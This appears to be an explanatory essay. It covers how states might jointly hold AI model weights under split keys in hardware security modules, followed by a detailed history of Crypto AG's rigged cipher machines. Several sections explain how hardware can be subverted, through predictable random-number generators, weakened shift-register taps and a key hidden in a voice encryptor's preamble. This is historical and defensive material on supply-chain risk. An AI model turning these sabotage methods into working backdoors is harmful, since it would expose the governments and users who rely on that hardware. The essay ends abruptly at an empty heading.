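# Crypto AG and the risk of subverted cryptographic hardware in multinational key custody

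## Shared custody of AI model weights and the hardware that holds the key

Cryptographic hardware generates and stores secret keys and uses them to encrypt or sign data. Governments, banks and cloud companies buy it from a fairly small number of specialist firms, and a buyer usually cannot tell from the outside whether a device does only what its manual describes. Intelligence services have exploited this, and the best-known case is Crypto AG, a Swiss maker of cipher machines. The CIA and West Germany's BND secretly bought the company in 1970 and used it to sell other governments machines whose messages the two services could read.

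The same problem would return if states jointly held the most capable AI models, encrypted under a key that no country could use alone, as several proposals since 2025 have suggested. The states would hold the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model. Chatham House describes them as the learned parameters that determine a model's behaviour, and *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) puts their number at hundreds of billions to trillions per model. Anyone with a usable copy and enough computers can run the model without the developer's permission. The member states would hold the key through a shared organisation, the custody body. It would need hardware to store the key, and that hardware would come from some country's industry.

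### Why states might hold weights together

A country that uses a model over the internet can lose access to it overnight. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, ordered the AI company Anthropic to suspend access to two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for every foreign national inside or outside the United States. Anthropic cut off all its customers to avoid difficulties in complying, according to *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis by the British defence think tank RUSI. The US government later lifted the controls, but its allies had seen how quickly it could impose them. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) warns more broadly that countries that depend on American or Chinese AI expose their economies and political systems to decisions made elsewhere.

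Holding the weights is a partial remedy. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), a paper on export controls for frontier AI, recommends that states keep both lawfully obtained weights and the capacity to run them. To show why the weights alone are insufficient, it cites Kimi K3, an openly released model that its developer, Moonshot, recommends running on sixty-four or more accelerators (specialised AI chips).

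If every member of a joint project took a full copy of the model, each copy would be another target for thieves, and a member that left would take the model with it. A shared key addresses the second risk by letting each member store the encrypted files while ensuring that nobody can open them until enough members agree.

### What the proposals contain

The most specific proposal is Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). (AGI, artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than people.) The project would have nine founding members: the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. It would encrypt the model weights and give each founding member a part. Decryption would require two-thirds of the founders, or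 six, to agree, so any four could block it. This is meant to guard against defection by the United States, which would have 52% of the votes and host half of the project's data centres. Forethought says the encryption scheme applies only "if technically feasible" and describes the note as closer to work in progress than its usual publications.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (June 2025) describes a similar arrangement for a different purpose, making it possible to pause AI development. Under what it calls model locking, AI chips would encrypt the weights during training, and a national or multilateral body would issue the decryption keys after assessing the model's risks. A more advanced version would require several parties to authorise release jointly. The paper cites an estimate that the hardware would take one to five years, and acknowledges that locking would not stop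 the developer from misusing the model internally.

A third version gives members a right to use the model instead of a joint veto. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, discuss AI chips sealed in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor that controls what the chip may do. A leading state could irrevocably share a model onto other states' chips, and the recipients could run it privately but not extract the weights. They also consider having the chips enforce the sharing, but find this technically difficult without a trusted third party acting as a kind of escrow agent.

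Other plans do not divide the key. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a US-led allied project in which licensed entities could adapt the finished model and offer access to it within their own countries. The Future of Life Institute describes a proof of concept in which one party leases a model to another inside secure Intel hardware, with an off-switch, and imagines the United States leasing models to allies on those terms. This arrangement protects the lender well but gives the borrower no say over the switch.

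As of November 2026, no group of states appears to have announced that it holds model weights under a shared key. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) argues that mid-sized economies should develop models together, and cites CERN and Airbus as precedents. In August 2026, Uppsala University (2026) still wrote that such a partnership "could begin" with a small group of countries. Governments have made more progress on supply chains. In November, the United States and nine partners signed a declaration on protecting AI technology from theft and smuggling and on securing the infrastructure behind it, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026), which mentions no plan to hold models jointly.

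The hardware is also unfinished. In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) ranked AI security needs by importance, drawing on interviews and a workshop with more than twenty leaders and experts. Designing and building a tamper-proof module to protect model weights came eighth. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that protecting weights against the most capable states could take many years.

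### From the weight file to the key share

Such a system would be built mostly from familiar parts, starting with the weight files. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, fills about a terabyte. The custody body encrypts these files with a single secret key, the weight key, which is 256 bits (32 bytes) long with the usual modern cipher. After that, it matters much less who has the files. *Protecting CPU AI On Edge TEEs* (2026) describes a system for protecting models on small devices. It assumes that an attacker can easily get the encrypted model, and relies on a key that is readable only inside a secure part of the chip.

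Once the weights are encrypted, the secret to protect is a 32-byte key rather than a terabyte of data. *CryptoTensors* (2025), a file format for encrypted weights, assumes that a trustworthy service holds the keys and leaves the protection of that service out of scope. That is reasonable for a file format, but the key service is most of the problem for a group of states that do not fully trust one another.

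The next layer is therefore a hardware security module (HSM), a tamper-resistant device that generates, stores and uses keys without releasing them in readable form. The layer above it is the quorum, the number of members that must take part before anyone can use the key. A quorum of t members out of n is written "t of n", so Forethought's rule would be 6 of 9.

A quorum can be imposed in two ways. In the first, a single HSM contains the whole key, and its software uses the key only after enough officials have presented their smart cards. Altered software could skip that check, so the key is only as safe as that one device. In the second, the key exists as key shares, pieces that are useless until enough of them are combined, and each member keeps its share in its own HSM. A subverted device then exposes only one share, unless it also created the key or reassembles it.

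*EigenAI* (2026), a design for running AI models verifiably, illustrates the second arrangement, although it protects users' requests and the model's replies rather than the model's weights. Its decryption key is split into n shares spread over a network. When a request needs checking, a secure area inside a processor first sends a signed statement, called an attestation, that proves what software it is running. The share-holders then send it their encrypted shares. The secure area rebuilds the key in temporary memory, decrypts the data, runs the check and wipes the key. Because one device briefly has the entire key in this design, cryptographers have also developed methods for several devices to generate and use a key without any of them ever holding all of it.

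A quorum also cannot protect the weights once the chips can decrypt them, whichever HSM it uses. The chips need decrypted weights to run a model, and an HSM is far too slow to decrypt a terabyte for them. It would more likely send them the weight key, encrypted so that only those chips could read it. From then on, the weights are only as secure as the chips and the building that houses them. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes to reduce this risk by having each chip encrypt weights before they leave it, possibly so that only specific other chips could decrypt them.

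### What an HSM does, and why its owner cannot look inside

An HSM is typically a card in a server or a box in a rack. It generates a key from unpredictable bits produced by a component on its own circuitry, so no person ever handles the key. It stores the key in protected memory, or encrypted under a master key that exists only inside the device. An outside computer uses the key by sending the HSM data with an instruction, such as "decrypt this", and receives the result but not the key.

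A key stored in only one HSM would be lost if that device failed, so it needs a backup. The HSM either encrypts the key so that another HSM, usually from the same maker, can restore it, or divides the key among several smart cards. The HSM destroys a key by overwriting it. A custody body could therefore destroy a model by erasing the key to its weights, provided that every copy of the weights is encrypted and no backup of the key remains.

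An HSM's protections apply to its owner too. The device has to withstand a corrupt administrator as well as a burglar, so it has no command that prints out a key, and sensors in the casing erase the memory if anyone drills, opens or freezes it. It accepts only software digitally signed by its maker, and makers seldom publish the source code. The owner can observe what goes in and what comes out, but can't tell from this whether the key was generated randomly or by a calculation somebody else can repeat. Opening the device to find out would normally destroy the key.

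### Sharing a secret with a straight line

The cryptographer Adi Shamir published the standard way to divide a key in 1979, and Forethought mentions it as one option. The method works because at least two points are needed to determine a straight line.

Suppose three members want any two of them to be able to recover a secret, a 2-of-3 quorum. They do all arithmetic modulo 17, which means that they keep only the remainder after dividing by 17. Let the secret be 9. Someone picks a random slope, say 6, giving the line

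f(x) = 9 + 6x (mod 17).

The secret is the height of the line at x = 0. The shares are its heights at 1, 2 and 3:

| Member | x | Calculation | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 9 + 6 = 15 | 15 |
| B | 2 | 9 + 12 = 21 | 4 |
| C | 3 | 9 + 18 = 27 | 10 |

Now A and C combine their points. Between x = 1 and x = 3, the line went from 15 to 10, a change of −5, which is 12 modulo 17. That change took two steps, so each step adds 6. Going back one step from A's point to x = 0 gives the secret, 15 − 6 = 9. A and B, or B and C, would get the same answer.

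Member A learns nothing about the secret from its own share, because every one of the seventeen possible secrets fits that share with some slope (15 if the secret is 0, 14 if it is 1, and so on), and all are equally likely. Real systems use a very large prime instead of 17, and for a quorum of t they replace the line with a curve that takes t points to determine. Each share is about as large as the secret, so it makes sense to split the 32-byte key and leave the terabyte of weights in ordinary encrypted storage.

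This depends on the slope being random. If A knew that the device always chose 6, A could subtract 6 from 15 to get the secret without anyone else's help.

### Why random numbers decide the strength of a key

The security of the weight key also depends on the random-number generator, the component that produces the unpredictable numbers from which keys are made. A 256-bit key has 2²⁵⁶ possible values, far too many for any computer to try. But if the generator can start from only 2³² internal states, it can produce only about 4.3 billion different first keys, and an attacker who understands the generator can try them all on an ordinary computer. Each of these keys is still 256 bits long and looks the same as a key from a sound generator.

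Most random number generators combine a physical source of noise with an algorithm that turns a small amount of that noise into as many bits as the device needs. A common source is the ring oscillator, a loop of logic gates that flips back and forth with tiny irregularities in its timing. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes a proposed chip design whose generator takes only about 70 transistors.

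Someone subverting the device could leave out the noise and have the algorithm encrypt the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on under a key known only to the maker. With a good cipher, the output would pass every statistical test for randomness. The maker could calculate every key the device had ever produced and the slope of every line it had used to share them.

### Who makes the devices

The table lists main makers and some smaller ones, with the country of each firm's headquarters as of 2025.

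| Maker | Headquarters | HSM products |
|---|---|---|
| Thales | France | Luna, payShield |
| Eviden (Atos group) | France | Trustway Proteccio |
| Entrust | United States | nShield |
| IBM | United States | Crypto Express |
| Marvell | United States | LiquidSecurity |
| Futurex | United States | several lines |
| Utimaco | Germany | u.trust, Atalla |
| Securosys | Switzerland | Primus |
| Crypto4A | Canada | QxHSM |
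| Sansec | China | several lines |

A custody body should check ownership again when it buys hardware, because product lines can pass to owners in other countries. The nShield line began at nCipher, a British firm, then passed to Thales in France in 2008 and to Entrust in the United States in 2019. The Luna line began in Canada and had American and Dutch owners before Thales acquired it.

Only three of Forethought's nine founding members, the United States, Germany and Canada, appear in the table. New Zealand or the Netherlands would most likely have to keep its share in a device built by another member's industry, or go outside the group to France or Switzerland, the home of Crypto AG. Aarne and Petrie expect existing commercial designs to be inadequate for this use because their makers planned for less determined attackers. They add that even a published design can contain a deliberate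 weakness that reviewers miss. As a precedent, they cite speculation that the US National Security Agency weakened Dual_EC_DRBG, a standardised random-number generator. What does a member risk by keeping its share in a device built by another member's industry?

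## How Crypto AG came to sell cipher machines that its owners could read

Governments that bought cipher machines from Crypto AG took much the same risk with their diplomatic and military messages. The company, based near Zug in Switzerland, sold to more than 120 countries, including Iran, India, Pakistan and the Vatican, according to *For decades, CIA read encrypted communications of allies and adversaries*, a Washington Post investigation reprinted in the Daily Herald. *Operation Rubicon*, by Dobson, Dymydiuk and Mainwaring, gives a lower figure of over sixty. The company rigged the machines it sold to all customers except friendly governments.

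### Two leaked histories

Most of the evidence for the years after 1970 comes from two internal histories. The CIA's historical branch completed a 96-page account in 2004, and German intelligence officials compiled an oral history in 2008. The Washington Post and the German broadcaster ZDF obtained both and published their findings in February 2020, but whoever supplied the documents allowed them to publish only excerpts. The CIA and the BND declined to comment, though American and German officials did not dispute that the documents were genuine.

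The most detailed technical account is Crypto Museum's *Operation RUBICON*, titled after the operation's code name from 1987 onward. Paul Reuvers and Marc Simons, who founded this online museum in the Netherlands, gave the journalists technical advice. They also draw on other internal German papers, an interview with a former Crypto AG engineer and the machines in their collection.

Both histories give the view of people who considered the operation a triumph, and the CIA's contains at least one mistake. It dates the death of Peter Jenks, the NSA mathematician behind several of the rigged ciphers, to 1979. According to Crypto Museum, he left the agency that year and died ten years later.

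Official documents cover part of the earlier period. The NSA has posted some 7,600 documents about the career of its cryptologist William Friedman, including censored versions of his correspondence with Crypto AG's founder (Kornbluh, 2020, *The CIA rigged foreign spy devices for years*). For the 1970s, one surviving document independently supports the leaked accounts. The minutes of an August 1975 meeting at the American electronics company Motorola list an NSA employee and a CIA employee as representatives of a consulting firm that was a CIA cover.

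### An understanding between two friends

Boris Hagelin, a Russian-born Swedish engineer, founded Crypto AG in 1952. He had made his fortune in the Second World War by licensing a portable cipher machine, the M-209, to the US Army. A typewriter factory built about 140,000 of them for the army. Friedman, then the army's leading codebreaker, had been Hagelin's friend since 1937.

After the war the United States could read most countries' secret messages, largely because they used Hagelin's older machines. His next model, the CX-52, threatened to end this. In 1950 Friedman proposed paying Hagelin $700,000 to sell only machines whose ciphers the Americans could break, which the intelligence services called "readable", and to let the CIA control sales of the CX-52. An official committee rejected the plan because it did not trust Hagelin, and a revised version failed in 1951. Hagelin nevertheless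 behaved as though the Americans had agreed. He passed on details of his customers, and in 1952 he sent Friedman a nearly finished CX-52 to examine.

Nobody wrote the arrangement down, so the sources date it differently. According to the Daily Herald report, the two men shook hands on it over dinner in Washington in 1951, while Dobson and colleagues date it to 1953, when the two sides negotiated again. Hagelin liked the United States and hoped for more orders from it. The Americans could also ruin his business by releasing surplus M-209s onto the market.

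The understanding worked poorly at first. The NSA would not give Hagelin its list of target countries, because the list would have revealed whom it was spying on, so he had to guess which sales it would object to. When unsold CX-52s piled up, he broke the understanding and in 1957 covertly sold 347 of them to countries the Americans wanted to keep them from.

Hagelin used secret model designations, which Crypto Museum's *Hagelin CX-52* lists, to keep track of which customers could have which version. The CX-52a was the most secure of the standard versions because its cipher wheels moved irregularly. The CX-52c was the weakest, and its wheels moved in the same way as those of the wartime M-209. Because the designations did not appear on the machine's label, two governments could own identically labelled machines that differed greatly in security.

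On 10 November 1960, the CIA and Hagelin replaced their understanding with a written licensing agreement. Hagelin could sell anything to NATO members, Switzerland and Sweden, and a chart attached to the contract set what every other country could buy. Crypto Museum puts his compensation at $600,000 for lost sales plus $75,000 a year, while the Daily Herald report gives $855,000 and a yearly retainer of $70,000.

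Brazil shows how the chart worked in practice. It had bought the CX-52/RT, a version that replaced the wheels with a punched tape of random characters. Such a machine is unbreakable if the tape stays secret and is never reused. After Hagelin learned that Latin America was on the restricted list, he persuaded the Brazilians to exchange their machines for a readable model. By 1969 Argentina was the only country in the region that still had a machine the NSA could not attack.

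### The purchase of 1970 and the hidden owners

Hagelin was in his late seventies by then, and the CIA feared what would happen if he died or sold to somebody else. French intelligence had approached him in 1967 with an offer to buy the company together with the Germans. The Germans came back in 1969 and invited the Americans to join. The CIA accepted on condition that the French stayed out.

The sale went through on 4 June 1970, and a memorandum on 12 June gave the CIA and the BND half the company each. Crypto Museum puts the price at 25 million Swiss francs, which it converts to about $7 million, while Daily Herald and Kornbluh give $5.75 million. The dollar figures may differ only because of the exchange rate used. At the 1970 rate of about 4.3 francs to the dollar, 25 million francs was about $5.8 million.

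The owners concealed their ownership through an arrangement that Hagelin had set up to save tax. A holding company in Liechtenstein owned Crypto AG, and the holding company had bearer shares, which belong to whoever physically has them, so no register had to contain the owner's name. A Munich trust company bought the rights from Hagelin and passed the shares to the office that managed the West German government's property, believing that office was the real buyer. The office gave the shares to the BND, which transferred half to the CIA.

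Each intermediary knew only its neighbour in the chain. Marxer and Goop, the Liechtenstein law firm that represented the holding company, believed the trust company was the owner, and the trust company did not know that the CIA was involved. According to the German history, the law firm's annual fee was "less for the extensive work but more for their silence and acceptance".

Siemens, the German electronics company, provided a second layer of cover. It had withdrawn from a plan to become a real half-owner in December 1969, but it agreed to pose as the owner if anyone asked. The claim was believable because Siemens already advised Crypto AG on technical matters in return for five per cent of sales.

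A buyer who investigated the company would have reached a law firm that did not discuss its clients. Crypto AG even used this arrangement in its defence when its chief executive, Armin Huber, argued in about 2000 that the Liechtenstein holding company made involvement by any third party impossible.

The BND sold its half to the CIA for about $17 million under terms signed in December 1993, and the shares changed hands on 30 June 1994. By then the company needed new money, the partners had quarrelled for years over whom to spy on, and Iran's arrest of the salesman Hans Bühler in 1992 had nearly exposed the operation. The CIA said it kept sharing the results with Germany, but a BND officer claimed that the Americans soon changed some of the algorithms so that the Germans could no longer read messages encrypted with them. If he was right, even a service that had helped rig the machines could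 lose its access when the design was later changed.

The CIA remained the owner until 2018 and for much of that time kept the unprofitable company in business. It then sold the assets for an estimated $50 million to $70 million. The company's managers bought the part of the business that served the Swiss government, and Andreas Linde, a Swedish entrepreneur, bought the brand and the part that served foreign customers. Linde said he never learned during the negotiations who the shareholders were.

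### Getting a weak design into production

The owners still had to get their ciphers past Crypto AG's engineers, who knew nothing of the arrangement. Mathematicians at the ZfCh, the West German cipher authority, prepared algorithms that Siemens presented as its own technical advice. The NSA sent its designs through Intercom Associates, the consulting firm named in the Motorola minutes, either directly to Crypto AG or to Motorola, which built them into products for Crypto AG. Motorola's chief executive knew that the designs came from American intelligence but believed that Siemens owned Crypto AG.

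At first, Sture Nyberg was the only member of the company's new board who knew about the CIA's involvement. From about 1980 the services also had a mathematician inside the company, the Swedish professor Kjell-Ove Widman. He met NSA and ZfCh specialists every six weeks to agree on changes, then gave the plans to Crypto AG's engineers as his own. The partners required a rigged algorithm to be "undetectable by usual statistical tests". If someone found the weakness, it had to look like a programming mistake or an operator's error.

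### A longer cycle that the NSA could predict

Jenks tried his first method on the mechanical CX-52 in about 1965. The machine had six wheels, each with a different number of pins around its rim. An operator set every pin to active or inactive according to the day's key. For each letter, the active pins determined how far the printing wheel turned. This distance was in effect a key number between 0 and 25, from which the machine subtracted the letter.

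Number the letters from A = 0 to Z = 25 and suppose that the key number is 20. The letter H is 7, so it becomes 20 − 7 = 13, which is N. The receiver's machine, with the same settings, produces the same key number and recovers 20 − 13 = 7, or H. (If a result is negative, add 26.)

The wheels then moved to give the next letter a new key number. If every wheel advances one step per letter, the pattern repeats only when all six return to their starting positions together. With wheels of 29, 31, 37, 41, 43 and 47 pins, this takes about 2.8 billion letters, the product of the six numbers. In the CX-52a, each wheel could move zero to five steps, depending on the pins. This irregular motion defeated the methods codebreakers had used on earlier machines, but it also removed the guarantee of a long cycle. With an unlucky choice of pins, the wheels could fall into a short loop and repeat the same key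 numbers.

Repetition is dangerous because the key number cancels out. If the machine uses the same key number k for two letters p₁ and p₂, anyone who subtracts one result from the other gets

(k − p₁) − (k − p₂) = p₂ − p₁,

which contains only the message. An analyst can try common words against such differences until both messages make sense. The Norwegian armed forces' cipher board examined a CX machine, probably an early prototype, and warned NATO in May 1952 that it was easy to choose a key with a short cycle and that nobody knew how to find one with a guaranteed long cycle.

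Jenks's modified version, the CX-52M, always produced a long cycle. Crypto AG advertised it as more secure, and customers ordered many of them. But its wheels moved in a pattern that the NSA could predict, which made it weaker than a well-configured CX-52. A customer who tested it for short cycles, the known fault, would have found none.

Some customers kept the original CX-52. Its strength depended on how the operator set the pins, so bad instructions could weaken it without any change to the machine. In the 1960s the CIA and NSA agreed to rewrite the manuals so that different customers would get different advice on secure use. Some evidence of this is a manual in the museum, from a machine that the French military police received in 1963. It has the same document number as the ordinary manual but gives better advice on using the machine properly.

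### Shift registers with a hidden pattern

Electronic machines gave the NSA much more scope because it could design the whole cipher itself. Their main component was the shift register, a row of cells that each contain a 0 or a 1. At every step, each bit moves one place to the left. The bit that falls off the end is the output, and the circuit fills the empty cell on the right with the sum of the bits at chosen positions, called taps. The sum is modulo 2, so 1 + 1 = 0.

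Take a register with four cells, taps on the first two, and the starting content 1000:

| Step | Register | Output | New bit (first + second) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1000 | 1 | 1 + 0 = 1 |
| 2 | 0001 | 0 | 0 + 0 = 0 |
| 3 | 0010 | 0 | 0 + 0 = 0 |
| 4 | 0100 | 0 | 0 + 1 = 1 |
| 5 | 1001 | 1 | 1 + 0 = 1 |

The register goes through all fifteen non-zero patterns before it returns to 1000. The sender adds the output bits to the message bits modulo 2, and a receiver whose register starts with the same contents adds the same output bits again to recover the message.

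If the second tap moves from the second cell to the third, the same register returns to 1000 after only six steps. This change involves a single wire and is invisible from the outside. Real machines combined several longer registers, so a designer had many such choices, and a buyer would have struggled to tell whether a weak choice was accidental or deliberate.

A single register is weak even with good taps, because anyone who knows the taps and sees four successive output bits knows the register's entire content. An analyst can get output bits by guessing part of a message, such as a standard greeting, and subtracting it from the intercepted text. A sound design combines the registers in a way that prevents this calculation. Jenks's designs appeared to do so but still let the NSA break the encryption. The Daily Herald report describes the flaw as a sequence that repeated soon enough for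 powerful computers to find the pattern, while Crypto Museum describes it as a sequence that was more or less predictable.

The first product was the H-460. According to Crypto Museum's *H-460*, Crypto AG delivered it in 1970, withdrew it because it was unreliable, and released it again in 1972 after Siemens helped redesign it. Its basic key had 25 letters, which allows up to about 2¹¹⁷ settings, but the key's length did not show how secure the machine was, just as it would not for a key from a predictable random-number generator. After complaints in 1976, the company fitted a stronger algorithm, different for each customer, but the NSA could still read the messages with more computing effort. The museum is still looking for a detailed description of the H-460's cipher logic, so the exact weakness remains unclear.

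In the HC-500 series, sold from 1977, the NSA's algorithm was a program running on a Motorola microprocessor, so updating it now meant replacing memory chips (three in the portable HC-520). The services used these updates to fix weaknesses that outsiders might find, while keeping their own access. Widman's 1981 version withstood an advanced attack by someone who knew part of the message, but the NSA could read messages encrypted with it as easily as before.

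### The machine that sent its own key

The CSE-280, a voice encryptor that Crypto AG introduced in 1971 with help from Siemens, instead sent its key with each transmission. The ZfCh designed its cipher. A digital voice encryptor begins each transmission with a preamble, a short signal that lets the receiving device synchronise with it, and the CSE-280 hid the key in this signal. To a customer the preamble would have looked like ordinary synchronisation data, but a listener who knew how to extract the key could decrypt the conversation without breaking the cipher. Hiding secret information in normal-looking outputs in this way is called a covert channel.

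Crypto Museum considers the CSE-280 the only Crypto AG machine that sent out its keys in this way, though the journalist Wayne Madsen suggested in 1998 that the company's equipment did so in general. The other machines had weakened ciphers, so the services had to intercept each message and then break it. The NSA used Cray supercomputers for this, the fastest of their day, while the ZfCh, which had none until 1985, relied on clever programming. The weakening could shorten the work from months to seconds.

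The owners had weakened the cipher in a way that was hard to recognise as sabotage, but that others could also exploit. Cuba could probably read at least some H-460 traffic from 1984, and in 1988 it shared its analysis and software with the East German secret police.

### What the owners read

By 1977 the NSA could read about 57% of the enciphered messages it intercepted, and it estimated that without the operation it could have read 29% at most. By about 1980 it was reading 96% of the traffic from electronic machines that the two services had influenced, compared with about 7% from new machines made by Gretag, a Swiss competitor outside their control. It also read 82% of messages from Hagelin's early mechanical machines and 50% of those from the CX-52. These older machines needed no rigging, so the company was valuable partly because customers kept using them.

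Iran was the most productive target. Crypto Museum reports that the Americans decrypted 19,000 Iranian messages in 1988, between 80 and 90% of the country's traffic. The Daily Herald report and Kornbluh also give a figure of about 19,000, but for the whole of the Iran–Iraq war. One of the accounts evidently misstates the passage they all draw on, and there is no way to tell which without the document.

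All these figures come from the leaked histories and related internal papers, which were written by people with reason to present the programme as a success. The counts of messages read are more reliable, because an agency needs such records for its own work. The estimates of what it would have read otherwise are much less certain, because they depend on what customers would have bought and how carefully they would have used it. According to Dobson and colleagues, the NSA initially saw little need to buy the company, because it believed that Crypto AG's customers weakened their own security by handling their machines badly. If so, the NSA might have read more than 29% anyway. The comparison with Gretag is also uncertain, because Gretag's customers may have been more careful.

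Bobby Ray Inman, who directed the NSA in the late 1970s, has publicly supported the general account. During the hostage crisis that began in 1979, President Carter regularly asked him how Iran's leaders were reacting to American messages. Inman said the agency could answer about 85% of the time, because both Iran and the intermediary, Algeria, used Crypto AG's machines.

The Soviet Union and China never bought from Crypto AG, so the operation mostly exposed countries that were weaker than the United States or friendly to it. NATO members were supposed to receive secure machines, but the NSA kept removing countries from the list of those due to get them. By the late 1980s, its targets among Crypto AG's customers included NATO members Italy, Spain, Greece, Portugal, Türkiye and Belgium. South Korea, another US ally and one of the nine founding members in Forethought's plan for a shared AI project,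 was also a target.

### Omnisec, Gretag and the other makers

Changing suppliers would not necessarily have helped. According to BND sources, Western services tried to gain influence over every company that wanted to make cipher equipment. Firms that cooperated received help with their algorithms and export licences, while those that refused could face a smear campaign among their customers.

Crypto Museum uses unreleased CIA and BND documents to sort the makers into three groups. The services owned Crypto AG, the Swiss firm Omnisec and one more company. They had some control over fourteen others, including Philips in the Netherlands, Siemens and Rohde & Schwarz in Germany, Datotek and Motorola in the United States, and Mils Electronic in Austria. Only Gretag and the Australian firm RanData were outside their control. The Daily Herald report partly supports this account. Former officials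 quoted there said that the CIA secretly bought a second firm and supported a third after the Germans left, but they did not name either firm. The evidence about Omnisec is stronger than for most of the makers, because a Swiss parliamentary inquiry found in 2020 that a second Swiss company had sold rigged equipment, and the broadcaster SRF identified it as Omnisec.

"Control" meant very different things at different firms. The owner of TeleSecurity Timmann, a small maker near Munich, cooperated willingly, but the BND still planted an engineer there, who wrote the algorithms for several years. It is unclear how far the influence went at Mils. Many of its machines used one-time keys, which are secure when the customer handles them correctly.

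Philips and Siemens developed the Aroflex, a secure cipher machine reserved for NATO use. In the 1980s the NSA learned that Türkiye planned to order more than it needed and use the surplus for its diplomatic messages. The NSA, Philips and the Dutch intelligence service then produced a special version for Türkiye that looked like a genuine Aroflex but contained a modified form of a weaker civilian model, which the NSA could break.

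From the 1970s on, the NSA and CIA repeatedly tried to buy Gretag, but its owner, the chemical company Ciba-Geigy, did not want to give up a profitable business. In 1991 Ciba-Geigy sold it to the American telecommunications company AT&T, which the CIA had encouraged to buy it. The Americans wanted control of the devices that encrypted messages between banks on the SWIFT network. Just before the sale, however, Gretag had transferred that part of the business to Omnisec, a newly founded Swiss company, apparently unaware that the CIA owned Omnisec as well.

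## Who noticed the weak machines, and why the sales continued

Several governments and some of Crypto AG's own engineers discovered that the company's machines were weak. Most of the governments whose reactions are known accepted a new cipher and kept buying. The table gives the main cases from the late 1970s and early 1980s, as Crypto Museum reconstructs them from the leaked histories. Those histories record the complaints that reached the company, so they would leave out a customer who found a flaw and left quietly, or who kept it secret in order to read a neighbour's messages.

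| Machine | Who found the weakness | Replacement | NSA's access afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| H-460 | Italy and Egypt, by 1976 | Stronger cipher, different for each customer | Kept, with more computing |
| CSE-280 | Syria, by 1976 | Cipher by the head of research | Lost |
| T-450 | Egypt, 1978 | NSA cipher | Kept, with more computing |
| MCC-314 | Yugoslavia, by 1978 | Cipher by company engineers | Unclear |
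| HC-500 series | A company engineer and the Argentine Navy, 1979 | NSA cipher | Kept, with more computing |
| HC-500 series | The company's mathematician, about 1980 | His own cipher, 1981 | Kept, as easily as before |

### Complaints and repairs

When Italy and Egypt demanded an explanation for the H-460, Heinz Wagner, who had just become chief executive, calmed them and took the machines back to fit the new cipher. Egypt complained again in the autumn of 1978, this time about the T-450, which encrypted teleprinter messages with a cipher similar to the H-460's. Dave Frasier, an NSA mathematician, designed a replacement that the NSA could still read. Jürg Spörndli, a Crypto AG engineer who did not know who owned the company, had made his own changes to the cipher, which the NSA could not break. After an argument inside the company, Egypt received Frasier's version, which would have looked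 to the Egyptians like a supplier correcting a fault.

In late November 1978, Yugoslav officials in Belgrade showed two visiting Crypto AG employees how they had broken the MCC-314, a machine for encrypting large volumes of traffic. West Germany's ZfCh had designed the machine's cipher. Two NSA officials flew to Frankfurt in December with a suitable replacement, but the company's engineers had already given Yugoslavia one of their own.

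The HC-500 series was a more serious problem because it was the company's main product, with more than 1,700 machines sold. In February 1979 Spörndli found he could break its cipher if he knew 100 characters of a message. Known text gives an attacker the cipher's own output, as with the four-cell register described earlier, but a sound cipher stays secure even then. Spörndli had probably picked up the idea at a seminar by Martin Hellman, an American pioneer of public cryptographic research. The NSA had meant the algorithm to last at least twenty years, and it had been on the market for about two. Frasier quickly designed a new version that resisted Spörndli's attack. The NSA and the ZfCh could still break it, though with considerably more difficulty.

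Argentina's navy found the same weakness in June 1979 and summoned Wagner to Buenos Aires. The military government was then killing opponents by throwing them out of aircraft, and Wagner feared the same fate. He immediately offered Frasier's version, which the navy accepted. But the navy mainly wanted to be able to attack its neighbours' messages, and a promise that the company would not tell those neighbours about the flaw. The CIA suspected that a former employee, Peter Frutiger, had tipped off the Argentines, but never proved it. If he did, the episode is weaker evidence that customers could find such flaws unaided.

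### Engineers who repaired too much

Frutiger had been head of research at Crypto AG. He repaired the MCC-314 in 1974 after Austria and Yugoslavia found a weakness in it, and later replaced the cipher in the CSE-280 voice encryptor when the Syrian army complained. The NSA discovered in late 1976 that it could no longer read Syrian traffic, which it valued highly. Wagner dismissed Frutiger in March 1977. The NSA and the CIA opposed the dismissal because they feared what a resentful former employee might say, and the NSA tried to find him another job without his knowledge.

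Frutiger gave a different account to a Swiss newspaper in 2020. He said he had known about the operation, had cooperated with the CIA and the NSA, and had resigned for reasons of conscience. Crypto Museum believes that the minutes of the 1975 Motorola meeting, which he attended, support his claim that he knew.

Wagner hired another capable engineer, Mengia Caflisch, in early 1978. She broke the HC-500 cipher even after the NSA had repaired it, and later found weaknesses in other products. She also gave a new machine, the HC-740, a cipher that the NSA could not break. By the time the agency had prepared a chip to weaken it, the factory was building the first fifty machines. The owners allowed these to be sold because the buyers were banks, which they did not consider intelligence targets.

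The engineers had better evidence of sabotage than the customers did, because they repeatedly saw management replace a strong cipher with a weaker one from outside the company, while a customer saw only one weak cipher, which might have been a mistake. Many engineers became suspicious, but they had no proof of who was behind the changes, and a manager could always claim to know better.

The owners wanted the next head of research to know the secret, but the man they finally agreed on could not cope with angry customers and suspicious colleagues. He began to drink and lost the job. Widman, the mathematician the services placed in the company in about 1980, did much better. As a respected professor he could overrule the engineers, though he found explaining his changes to them the most demanding part of the job. He openly discussed the weaknesses with customers, pointed out that the ciphers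 predated him, and promised to fix them.

### How Widman explained away the Falklands War

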